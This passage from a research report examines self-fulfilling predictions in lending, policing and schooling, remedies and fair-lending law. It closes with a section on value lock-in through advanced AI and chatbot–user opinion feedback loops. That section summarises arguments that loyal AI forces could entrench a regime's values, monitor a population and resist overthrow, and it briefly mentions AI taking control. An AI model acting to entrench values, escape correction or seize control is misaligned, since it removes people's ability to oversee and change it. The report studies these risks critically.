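Part of the reason may be that a warning has no effect unless someone acts on it. Liu and colleagues note that Wisconsin gave schools no set instructions for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. The students' circumstances may matter more. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues found that school and district data identified students in need of help about as well as individual scores did, and that five schools accounted for 10 percent of the state's dropouts. Labeling one student is unlikely to change much if the causes lie in the school or district.

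### How common strong loops may be

The table compares the best evidence from each case on whether a prediction helped to make itself true.

| Case | What varied | Main finding | Did the prediction make itself true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOLC maps | Lines between nearly identical areas | About 40% of the gap in house values between C and D areas | Partly |
| Swedish list | Date of publication | No detectable effect on parents' jobs or earnings | Not detectably |
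| Los Angeles trial | Algorithm's map or analyst's map | No rise in arrests per crime | Not detectably |
| Jabri's jurisdiction | Crimes used to draw the map | About 3 fewer serious crimes per 1,000 target areas | No, the reverse |
| Wisconsin warnings | Cut-off in the risk score | Graduation up 5%, but possibly unchanged | No, perhaps the reverse |

None of the four modern studies found a strong self-reinforcing loop in a system that people were using. Evidence that a model influences the people it makes predictions about is therefore not enough to show that such a loop exists. The effect of a prediction depends largely on how people respond to it. A lender who expects a default may charge more and make default more likely, while a teacher who expects a student to drop out may step in to help.

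Four studies are too few to estimate how common strong loops are. They also may not be typical, because researchers could study these systems only if their predictions were published or stored, and many companies do neither.

The studies also cover short periods. At the HOLC lines where the two sides were nearly identical in 1930, the gap in the Black share of residents had grown by only 1.3 percentage points by 1940, so a researcher who stopped there might have reported a null result. By 1970, the gap had grown by 8.4 points.

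These cases also don't test the lock-in that arises when a prediction prevents anyone from collecting the data that would correct it. Wisconsin learned whether high-risk students graduated, and people in Los Angeles could report a burglary wherever the police were patrolling.

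## Remedies and how to check that they work

A lender that refuses everyone in an area can test its prediction by lending to some of them anyway. This is called exploration, and it means accepting some cases that the model would reject, to learn their outcomes. Unlike other remedies, it supplies the missing outcomes instead of working around them.

### Lending to find out

In the earlier lending example, the lender refuses to lend in an area because it predicts a 30 percent default rate there. Two rounds of trial loans, each priced for the risk the lender predicts, are enough to reopen lending.

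The table shows the cost if the lender earns $300 on each repaid loan and loses $1,700 on each default. At these amounts, the lender breaks even at its cut-off, a default rate of 15 percent. For simplicity, a repaid loan earns the same amount whatever its price.

| Round | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Average profit on 100 loans | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trial) | 30% | 20% | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
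| 2 (trial) | 20% | 15% | $0 | −$10,000 |
| 3 | 15% | 12.5% | $5,000 | −$5,000 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 11.25% | $7,500 | $2,500 |

The lender has recovered its loss by the fourth round, but the borrowers may take longer. Twenty of the first hundred defaulted, although only five would have defaulted at the lender's lowest price, and all twenty now have damaged credit files.

A better trial would charge the same price as in an ordinary area, where the lender predicts that 10 percent of borrowers will default. Ten of the hundred borrowers would default, the lender would make $10,000, and one round would be enough to reopen lending. But the old prediction may have come true in the meantime. In the version of the example where ten years without credit ran the area down, 20 percent would default even at the ordinary price, and the lender would lose $10,000 and have no reason to reopen lending.

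A small trial can also fail through bad luck. If the true default rate is 10 percent, a trial of 30 loans has about an 18 percent chance of producing a rate above 15 percent, and the lender would then close the area again. With 100 loans, the chance is about 4 percent. The lender should therefore fix the size of the trial in advance and not stop after a few early defaults.

A lender may not want to pay for a trial even if it would be profitable. Once borrowers in the area have repaid their loans, their credit files improve and rival lenders can compete for them. The first lender bears the whole loss but gets only part of the benefit, which is an argument for sharing the cost through a public guarantee or requiring every lender to take part.

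A few lenders have randomized approval. *Expanding Credit Access* (2010), by Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, describes a South African consumer lender that encouraged its staff to approve a random selection of applicants it had narrowly rejected. The loans left borrowers better off on a range of measures, and there was some evidence that they were profitable. *The Impacts of Microcredit* (2015), by Augsburg, De Haas and colleagues, reports less encouraging results from a similar experiment in Bosnia. Borrowers were more likely to be self-employed, but there was no evidence that household incomes rose and some evidence that savings fell.

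Both experiments used small loans to people just below the cut-off. They provide little evidence about a redlined area where the lender would refuse nearly everyone. Mortgage defaults also take much longer to appear than defaults on small loans.

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) argues that lenders have little room for live experiments, because measuring long-term harm to a protected group would require using rules they expected to fail. That would be unethical and violate fair-lending regulations. The objection is weaker for a trial that only adds loans, although a borrower who defaults on an added loan can still end up worse off than if the lender had refused.

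American law also limits how lenders can choose people for a trial. In April 2026 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) restricted special purpose credit programs, which lenders use to reach groups with poor access to credit. According to the law firm Venable's summary, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), for-profit lenders can no longer use certain protected characteristics to decide who qualifies. A lottery among all refused applicants, or all those in one area, would not select people by race, so it should be easier to defend.

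### Correcting records of past loans

Mortgage trials take years, so a lender may first try to correct its existing records. If high prices caused some of the recorded defaults, the lender can estimate how many and subtract them. In the example, each point of predicted risk raises the price enough to add half a point to the default rate. When 20 percent of borrowers default at the price for a 30 percent risk, the price accounts for 15 points and the underlying risk is 5 percent.

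The correction is accurate only if the estimate of the price's effect is accurate. If the lender believed that each point added to the price raised the default rate by 0.3 points, it would put the underlying risk at 11 percent. It can check which estimate is right by charging borrowers the lowest price. If 5 percent of them default, the first estimate was right, and if 11 percent do, the second was.

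Copied decisions need a different correction. In *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, Tenev (2024) compared several methods on American mortgage applications. These methods are usually hard to judge because nobody knows which of the old decisions were unfair. Tenev therefore added a known bias to real data and tested whether each method could remove it.

The data covered about 2.07 million applications from 2018 for 30-year home purchase loans. Lenders had denied 9.5 percent of Hispanic or Latino applicants and 6.2 percent of others. Tenev changed randomly chosen approvals of Hispanic applicants to denials until their denial rate doubled to about 19 percent. Tenev then trained XGBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, to predict the altered decisions. The inputs included credit score, income, debts, property value and county.

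Tenev compared four remedies:

- **Exclusion.** Train the model without the applicant's ethnicity.
- **A penalty.** Train the model to predict accurately while also penalising any association between its predictions and ethnicity.
- **Averaging.** Train the model with ethnicity as an input. Then predict each applicant's result once as Hispanic and once as non-Hispanic, and average the two according to the groups' shares of the population.
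- **The most favourable prediction.** Make the same two predictions and keep the better one.

The table shows results on applications that Tenev kept out of the training data. The AUC in the last column measures how well each model's ranking of applicants matched the lenders' original decisions.

| Method | Hispanic applicants denied | Others denied | AUC against the original decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
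| Exclusion | 17.3% | 6.4% | 0.784 |
| Penalty | 10.9% | 6.9% | 0.704 |
| Averaging | 13.5% | 6.7% | 0.785 |
| Most favourable prediction | 13.6% | 6.7% | 0.785 |
| Altered decisions | 19.3% | 6.2% | |
| Original decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% | |

Excluding ethnicity removed only about a fifth of the added bias, because other inputs, such as county, acted as proxies for it. Averaging removed about three-fifths. When ethnicity is included in training, the effect of the unfair denials can be assigned to the weight on ethnicity itself, leaving the weights on the other inputs mostly unaffected. Averaging then cancels the effect of ethnicity.

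Suppose the model gives an applicant a 92 percent chance of approval as a non-Hispanic person and 80 percent as a Hispanic person. Hispanic applicants were 7.2 percent of the sample, so the weighted average is about 91 percent, nearly the same as the most favourable prediction. The two methods gave such similar results because both treat almost everyone as non-Hispanic.

The penalty brought the denial rates closest together, but partly by denying the wrong people. It identified the fewest of the applicants whom lenders had actually denied, and it rejected more creditworthy non-Hispanic applicants than any other method. A lender that compared only the gap in denial rates would choose the penalty despite these errors. The AUC alone would not distinguish exclusion from averaging, even though exclusion denied many more Hispanic applicants. A useful check therefore needs both measures, and preferably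 some cases where the right answer is known.

None of the methods fully restored the original decisions, partly because a lender wouldn't know how many denials were false. Tenev set every model to deny about 7.2 percent of applicants, the rate in the altered data, rather than the original 6.5 percent. Across all the applications, that difference amounts to about 14,000 extra denials, whichever method is used.

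### When the old bias was about location

Tenev's second test comes closer to redlining. Instead of choosing Hispanic applicants at random, Tenev denied applications from the census tracts with the highest shares of Hispanic residents, until there were as many false denials as before. Some of the applicants in these tracts were not Hispanic.

Taking the most favourable prediction now left in place two-thirds of the false denials of Hispanic applicants and nearly half of those of other applicants. It worked badly because it relies on lenders having treated some group well, and in the affected tracts they had turned everyone down. Averaging over both ethnicity and county worked much better, even though the bias followed census tracts, which are smaller than counties.

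To use this remedy, a lender has to know that the old decisions were based on location. This is a practical reason to find out who made a decision, and on what information, before trying to correct it. The lender also gives up any legitimate predictive information in the county variable, such as the effect of a weak local job market.

The comparison has other limits. Tenev reports no confidence intervals, so the small differences between methods may be due to chance. Tenev's unfair denials were random, but real loan officers probably discriminate most in borderline cases, where unfair denials would be harder to distinguish from justified ones. The original decisions may also have been biased, and a method that restored them perfectly would restore that bias. All the models predict approval rather than repayment. Averaging would not correct a repayment model if high prices had caused borrowers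 to default, because those defaults would be real.

### What the lender tries to maximise

A lender can also change the goal it sets for its model. Palit and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with Eutopia, a loan market simulated over many rounds. It has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, whose starting wealth comes from American census data and is higher on average for men. People who repay a loan become richer. Wealthier groups apply more often, and each approval temporarily encourages more applications from the same group.

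Palit and colleagues compared two ideas of fairness for a lender's algorithm that learns by trial and error which applicants to approve. Equality of opportunity means the lender approves creditworthy men and women at the same rate, and equality of outcome means men and women end up equally wealthy. The researchers tried three ways of building each idea into the lender's goal: penalising the gap between the groups, rewarding the result for the worse-off group, and rewarding the sum of both groups' results.

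The table shows averages over ten runs for an algorithm that takes account of how applicants respond to its decisions.

| Goal added to profit | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Standard deviation of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.50 | 1,181 | 110 |
| Opportunity: penalise the gap | 7.44 | 1,087 | 332 |
| Opportunity: help the worse-off group | 6.71 | 208 | 1,329 |
| Opportunity: raise the sum | 6.76 | 535 | 1,187 |
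| Outcome: penalise the gap | 4.91 | 47 | 82 |
| Outcome: help the worse-off group | 1.27 | 3,082 | 27 |
| Outcome: raise the sum | 4.72 | 1,956 | 1,013 |

Penalising the wealth gap nearly closed it, and the lender kept about two-thirds of the maximum profit. The other two versions of equality of outcome left larger gaps than lending for profit alone did, so including wealth in the goal was not enough on its own.

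The apparent second choice has a misleadingly small average gap of 208, probably because gaps in favour of men in some runs cancelled out gaps in favour of women in others. Ten positive gaps with that average could have a standard deviation of at most about 660, and the reported one is twice that.

Equality of opportunity failed because the lender could satisfy it early. With the penalty on unequal approval, the difference in approval rates fell to 0.01, and the penalty then hardly affected the lender's decisions. But men applied four times as often as women and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who got a loan in a given round peaked at 5 to 7 percent and then fell to as little as 1.8 percent, while the share of men rose to between 9 and 12 percent. Across the three versions, 15 to 26 percent of each group never received a loan. With the penalty on the wealth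 gap, almost everyone received at least one.

These results depend heavily on how the simulated borrowers behave:

- **Default costs the borrower nothing.** A loan can make someone richer but never poorer, so lending to almost everyone looks better than it would in reality. In the model by Liu, Dean and colleagues that an earlier section described, a default lowers the borrower's credit score.
- **Each person's risk of default is fixed.** Borrowers do not become riskier as they take on more debt or safer as they grow richer.
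- **Richer groups apply more.** This keeps reopening the wealth gap even when approval rates are equal. If men and women applied equally often, equal approval would probably do much better.
- **The lender knows each applicant's sex.** American law forbids lenders to base credit decisions on sex, so a lender there could not use the winning policy in this form.

The simulation is therefore weak evidence that a real lender should aim for equal wealth. Palit and colleagues present it as a way of comparing algorithms, not as a general recommendation. It is more persuasive as a warning that a lender that checks only its approval rates will not notice when one group has stopped applying. Lenders should therefore also count applications and the people who have never had a loan.

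One lender would also find it difficult to give up a third of the profit if its competitors did not. A change on that scale would probably require a law.

### Did the laws against redlining reverse its effects?

Between 1968 and 1977, Congress passed four main laws against discrimination in lending. The descriptions below follow the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 801 (Bonta)* (2026), an analysis of a state lending bill.

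| Law | What it does |
|---|---|
| Fair Housing Act, 1968 | Bans discrimination in housing, including home loans |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act, 1974 | Bans discrimination in all kinds of credit, such as credit cards and car loans |
| Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, 1975 | Makes many lenders publish data on individual mortgages |
| Community Reinvestment Act, 1977 | Tells federal bank supervisors to encourage banks to meet local credit needs |

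The first two laws forbid certain decisions. The third lets regulators look for suspicious patterns, although the published data are not enough to prove discrimination. The fourth comes closest to exploration because it encourages banks to lend in places they might otherwise avoid.

In *Persistence of Prejudice* (2018), Krimmel tested whether the effects of redlining disappeared once it was illegal. Krimmel used censuses from 1940 to 2010 for 2,055 tracts along the lines between C and D areas in 51 cities, with a difference-in-differences design that compared tracts on either side of the same stretch of line.

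Between 1940 and 1970, the number of homes in D tracts fell about 20 percent behind the number in neighbouring C tracts. The D side added almost no homes on net, while the C side grew. Population density fell behind by a similar amount. The size of the effect on housing is uncertain. In the main comparison, D tracts ended up with 471 fewer homes than expected, but when Krimmel matched each D tract with its nearest C tract, the shortfall was only 174.

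After redlining became illegal, the gap in population density did not close, and the housing gap widened. Between 1970 and 2010, the gap in the Black share of residents narrowed by about 5 percentage points, and the gap in home ownership narrowed by about 1.5 points. People can move within a few years of a change in lending rules, but a law that corrects lenders' decisions does not supply the houses that went unbuilt decades earlier.

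The recovery was also weakest where redlining had done much of its harm. In D tracts where more than a quarter of residents were Black in 1940, the housing stock fell by a further 22 percent after the laws, compared with D tracts that had been almost entirely white. Most of the gains in home ownership were in the whiter tracts.

Krimmel's results do not show that the laws caused the narrowing, because the laws applied to every city at about the same time, leaving no cities without them for comparison. Krimmel also warns that urban renewal projects in formerly redlined areas could make the laws look more effective than they were. The Fair Housing Act came nine years before the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, which works mainly through bank examinations, though Krimmel calls it a ban and treats 1977 as the end of legal redlining. The effects of the two laws are hard to separate because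 the census is taken only every ten years.

The same problem applies to the gaps that Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder found fading after 1970. A stronger test would use rules that treat similar places differently. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, for example, banks get credit for lending in tracts whose median income is below 80 percent of the surrounding area's. Researchers can compare lending in tracts just below that threshold with lending in tracts just above it.

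### Should lenders be liable for unintended effects?

The main American legal tool against unintended discrimination is disparate-impact liability. It makes a lender responsible for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group, unless the lender has a sufficient business reason for it.

The federal government has recently moved away from this approach. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. A year later the CFPB removed it from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21, 2026. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the Bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. Another law firm's guide, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate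 Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), notes that courts may disagree with the CFPB's reading of the law.

Mortgages also come under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under that Act (NCSHA, *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*). In January, HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed removing its own disparate-impact regulations, which date from 2013. Removing them would leave the courts to decide how the claims work. Kelly (2026), in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, therefore advises housing providers to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects. A mortgage lender could still face a claim over a model that would no longer concern the CFPB.

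Some states are doing more. In California, AB 801 became law on September 30, 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 801*, 2026). It requires state officials to check, at least once every four years, that the banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders they supervise comply with laws against discrimination in mortgage lending. The first version of the bill would have gone further by requiring lenders to serve low-income communities and communities of color, with public ratings and fines of up to $100,000 for those that regularly failed.

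The Greenlining Institute, which sponsored the bill, argued that existing protections mean little if nobody checks whether lenders follow them. California's bankers replied that the examinations would duplicate existing ones and raise the cost of mortgages. Because the examination findings are confidential, outside researchers will find it hard to judge whether the law works.

Supporters of disparate-impact liability argue that it covers discrimination that a test of intent would miss. NCLC, a group of consumer lawyers, says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that the new rule "guts" the CFPB's enforcement of fair lending. In *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, Lehman (2026) calls the doctrine an important tool in housing.

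In Tenev's experiment, for example, the model that did not use ethnicity denied 17.3 percent of Hispanic applicants, and other factors fully explained each of its predictions. An investigator looking for intent would find only that the developer had removed ethnicity from the data. The investigator could find the extra denials only by comparing the model's effects.

The CFPB's case against disparate-impact liability is mainly legal. It argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't authorise disparate-impact claims. According to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026), the Bureau also notes that the Supreme Court has not recognised these claims under every anti-discrimination law.

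There are practical objections too. A gap in approvals may reflect real differences in applicants' finances, as most of it did in the mortgage applications that Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo studied. A lender worried about lawsuits might approve loans that borrowers can't repay, or adjust its decisions to balance approvals by race. Such adjustments could make decisions less accurate, as Tenev's penalty method did when it narrowed the gap.

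The business-reason defence answers part of this objection, because a lender may keep a practice that really does predict repayment. But it also limits what disparate-impact liability can do about feedback loops. If high prices caused defaults in an area, a lender has an obvious business reason to use a model that predicts those defaults accurately. The doctrine is therefore better suited to copied decisions and unnecessary proxies than to self-fulfilling predictions.

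### The European rule on feedback loops

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. This duty was due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed it to December 2, 2027 for credit scoring.

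The wording may not cover some of the loops in this report's examples. A bank that keeps each model fixed for a year and then trains a replacement could argue that neither model continues to learn. A refusal affects later data because the outcome is never recorded, which is harder to describe as a biased output influencing an input. If a high price causes the default that the model predicted, the prediction will look accurate instead of biased.

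A regulator could look for all three by asking the lender for records of every prediction, the price or decision that followed, and the data used to train each new model. Few historical lenders kept such records. The regulator could then ask the lender to make a small number of trial loans in the areas that the model refuses. If those borrowers default much less often than the model predicted, the lender's safeguards have failed, even if the model is accurate for the people it accepts.

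## Using historical records to study value lock-in in advanced AI

The measured effects of redlining lasted for decades. Some philosophers and AI researchers worry that advanced AI could fix one period's moral or political values in place for thousands or millions of years, which they call value lock-in. Nobody has observed it, so the case that it could happen rests on arguments, mathematical models and a few early studies of chatbots.

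### What counts as value lock-in

The philosopher William MacAskill brought the idea of value lock-in to a wide audience in the 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. One of its examples is ancient China, where many schools of thought competed until one ideology won and change became much harder. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), MacAskill writes that moral worldviews are competing in the same way today, and that new technology could end the competition. The review adds that historians also call this period of open debate the Warring States period, so the diversity may have depended on the lack of a strong central government.

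Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives a more exact definition. Global value lock-in happens at a particular time if powerful actors might have adopted many different values before then, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt others. Suppose four value systems each have a 25 percent chance of prevailing. If a war raises one system's chance to 97 percent and lowers the others to 1 percent each, the war has locked that system in.

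This definition depends on how predictable the future has become, regardless of what keeps the values in place. By contrast, showing lock-in after redlining would require finding something that kept renewing the gap between neighbourhoods. Definitions also differ on duration. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mean at least millions of years, while *Here Are The Pathways*, a post about how lock-in could come about, includes anything that lasts for centuries.

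### The argument that AI could keep values fixed

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would make lock-in feasible, but say much less about how likely lock-in is.

The first step is to store the values. Judges interpreting a written constitution have to guess what its authors would have thought about new problems. With AGI, an institution could store a whole AI system that had learned its founders' views in detail, and consult it on hard cases. Spare copies would protect the system from damage. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and a vote among nine is wrong about once in 80 million.

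Next, the institution needs staff who act on those values. AI systems could replace its officials and soldiers if someone has solved the alignment problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think solving an easier version of this problem would be enough. The systems would only need to match human ability, and an institution that could ban rival AI could use slow, expensive ones.

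The systems' values might still drift as they learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could regularly reset them, or restart the original system and ask it to check their decisions. At the extreme, it could forbid any philosophical reasoning that might change its values.

The last step is to prevent anyone from overthrowing the institution. Past regimes lost power through invasion, the deaths of their leaders, new technology and rebellion. Hitler intended his Reich to last a thousand years, but it lasted 12. A world government with loyal AI forces would have no foreign enemies and no human soldiers who might mutiny, and it could monitor the population. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident in the first and third steps and somewhat less certain of the second.

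MacAskill extended the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). People might preserve their values by living indefinitely or by designing successors who share them. Two countries could also bind themselves with an AI-enforced treaty, so lock-in might not need a world government. MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control. He based that figure on personal judgement rather than a calculation.

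A regime could become permanent without securing itself forever at the start. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the idea that a short period of entrenchment can lead to a longer one. Suppose a government has a 10 percent chance of collapse in every decade. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is then about 1 in 38,000. But if it uses each decade to halve the risk in the next, it has an 81 percent chance of lasting forever. If the risk instead fell more slowly, to 5 percent, 3.3 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, the government would eventually collapse.

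### Objections to the argument

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias) that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Immortality also doesn't let anyone take over the world, since it is easy to imagine many immortal beings competing. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on a single power becoming dominant, and Hanson doubts that AI would give any group a large enough lead.

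Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make dominance an explicit condition, so this objection mainly concerns how likely lock-in is. Drift challenges the feasibility of lock-in more directly. They acknowledge that human values seem to be mixed up with habits and intuitions, and that an AI's might be too. Majority voting works well against random errors, but a thousand copies of an AI that read the same persuasive argument could all change their minds together. They propose giving the copies different summaries of the evidence, which would help only if the summaries led to different mistakes.

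It is also unclear how much leaders' deaths contribute to political change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. If Sandberg is right, ending death would remove a fairly small cause of political change.

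Careful reflection might also lead very different institutions to similar values, in which case their starting values would matter less. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that lock-in would then be possible only for institutions that refused to reflect.

Trying to prevent lock-in could be risky too. MacAskill's book proposes a long period of worldwide reflection and limits on how far one country can outgrow the rest. Hanson replies that any body strong enough to enforce these measures could lock in its own values. Some people who take lock-in seriously still regard the case for it as incomplete. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky calls his own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

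### A loop between a chatbot and its users

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study a less dramatic route to lock-in that needs no world government. Chatbots learn opinions from people, repeat them to other people, and then learn from what those people say. The researchers define lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, and predict that this loop will eventually cause it.

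In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one language model all try to estimate an unknown number μ. In each round, everyone makes a new observation with some random error. Everyone also hears a second opinion, the people from the model and the model from the people. A belief consists of a best guess and a precision, which measures confidence. The precisions change as follows:

q(person, t + 1) = p(person, t + 1) + λ₂ q(model, t)

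q(model, t + 1) = p(model, t + 1) + λ₁ Σ q(person, t)

Here p is the precision from someone's own observations, and q also includes what they have heard. λ₂ is how much people trust the model, and λ₁ is how strongly the model learns from each person. The new best guess is an average of the guesses, weighted by these precisions.

The trouble is that people treat the model as an independent source, although it is partly repeating their own earlier beliefs. A belief reaches the model with weight λ₁ and returns to N − 1 people with weight λ₂, so each round trip multiplies its weight by

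(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's belief converges to the truth if this product is at most 1, and that the probability of reaching the truth is zero if it is above 1. The product sets a threshold for convergence, much as εβ/γ does in the theory of repeated retraining.

With 100 people and both trust values at 0.11, the product of all three numbers is 1.21. After 50 round trips, the group counts its first beliefs about 14,000 times over, and new observations, which arrive at a steady rate, never outweigh them. With both trust values at 0.09, the product is 0.81 and the echo of those first beliefs almost disappears.

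The theorem counts a belief as false if it differs from μ at all, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. In the example with a product of 1.21, the final belief would typically differ from μ by only about 3 percent of the usual error in a single observation. The group would be far too confident, but its belief would be nearly right because its first beliefs already pooled 100 people's independent observations. The group would be seriously wrong only if the early observations were few or wrong in the same direction.

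The condition also seems easy to meet, but only because N can be huge. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the model averages its users, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the product is λ₂, so lock-in requires people to trust the model more than themselves.

Moral questions may have no correct answer μ for beliefs to miss, but the finding that the earliest opinions permanently dominate above the threshold still applies.

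Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The authority read everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary, and the simulated people updated their views. The topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether a falling population is good for future generations.

On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, opinions that began in two camps with an average near 0.5 ended around 0.9 after 200 rounds. But the same model played every part, so the convergence may partly reflect the model's biases. A useful control would be an authority that never saw the group's opinions, because if the simulated people still converged, the loop would not be the cause.

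### Diversity in chat messages after GPT updates

The researchers also looked for the loop in WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over about a year on a website offering free access to OpenAI's GPT models. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated. A language model then listed the concepts in each conversation and picked out the 2.5 percent most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

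To measure diversity, they arranged all 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with similar concepts in the same cluster. They took pairs of concepts from users' messages, found the smallest cluster containing both, and calculated

D = 1 − log R / log T

where T is the size of the whole tree and R is the average of T divided by the size of that cluster. D is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

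They expected diversity to turn downwards whenever the website switched to a new version of GPT. They tested this with a regression kink design, a method for detecting a sudden change in the slope of a trend. The table shows the results for their main measure, applied to concepts related to values.

| Test | Direction of diversity | Significant at the 5 percent level? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-period trend, GPT-4 | Down | Yes |
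| Whole-period trend, GPT-3.5 | Up | Yes |
| Switch to GPT-3.5's June 2023 version | Down | Yes |
| Switch to GPT-3.5's January 2024 version | Down | Yes |
| Switch to GPT-4's January 2024 version | Down | Yes |
| Heavy users, after each update | Down | No (p = 0.07) |

The test on heavy users compared each person's messages before and after updates. All six versions, which used different measures or subsets of the data, pointed to a fall in diversity, but only two were significant (p = 0.030 and 0.035). In those two, each update lowered diversity by about a seventh of the standard deviation of the variation the regression left unexplained. Multiplying the p-values by six to correct for the six tests gives 0.18 and 0.21. The evidence is therefore weak, although this correction is too strict because the tests overlap.

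The main measure, D, is also very sensitive to repetition. It would fall from 1 if every pair of concepts were unrelated to about 0.30 if just 1 percent of pairs were identical. A modest rise in people asking about the same news story could therefore look like a collapse in diversity. D also measures the diversity of topics, not opinions, so a person arguing for abortion and a person arguing against it add the same concept.

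Several things other than a feedback loop could change the trend when a new version arrives:

- **Different users.** A version that is better at one task attracts people who want that task done.
- **Different answers.** If the new version's replies are more alike, people's follow-up questions will be too, even if the model learned nothing from earlier users.
- **Changes to the website.** GPT-4 was missing from the data for about four months, and users may have moved between models.
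- **Outside events.** An election or a war near the switch could concentrate attention on a few topics.

A feedback loop requires that a model changes what people write and that a later model learns from the changed writing. Qiu and colleagues assume the second part, because they don't know what data OpenAI used for each version. They call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why diversity fell.

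*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 240 people to interact with either GPT-5.5 or Talkie, a model trained on text published before 1931. Participants predicted how the model would judge morally contested situations. Those who used Talkie became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral. The experiment shows that a short exchange with a model can change an opinion, but it doesn't show how long the change lasts.

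Talkie shows how one model's preferences can enter another's training. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded Talkie's answers during its training to follow instructions. After this training, a smaller version of Talkie answered in the list format of a modern web article. Neither study traced a changed human opinion into a later model's training data, which would complete the loop.

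### Language models that know only the past

Talkie belongs to a new family of models that researchers could use to test, against the historical record, whether AI values resist change. An early project, *ProgressGym* (2024), used nine centuries of text and 18 historical language models to study whether AI systems can keep up with moral progress. Its models started from Meta's Llama 3, which had already learned from the modern web. Most later projects train models from scratch on old text to keep modern knowledge out.

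Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built one of these models, TypewriterLM, and compared it with four others. They asked each model about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. The table shows how often each model described an event correctly, even if it got the year wrong.

| Model | Period of its text | Parameters | Events before its cut-off | Events after its cut-off |
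|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | Up to 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 3.29 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.34 billion | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Other teams have built Ranke-4B, a group of models with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which covers Polish text from before 1918.

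To test whether a model trained on old text resists moral change, a researcher could ask it about women's suffrage or racial segregation, train it further on text from later decades, and ask again. Any model needs some new text to change an answer, so the researcher could compare moral questions with factual ones that were equally common in the old text. If the model needed ten times as much new text to change its answers about segregation as to learn who had won an election, its moral views would be unusually resistant to change.

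Talkie's developers also provide a model for such comparisons, which they call its modern twin (talkie-lm, *talkie 13b*). The twin has the same architecture and used the same amount of computation, but learned from the modern web. Training it on old text would show whether modern values are any easier to change than old ones.

#### Leaks from later decades

The figures in the last column of the table are low partly because TypewriterLM has poor recall. It could describe only a fifth of the events from before its cut-off. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, about 3 percent of later events may have been in its training text.

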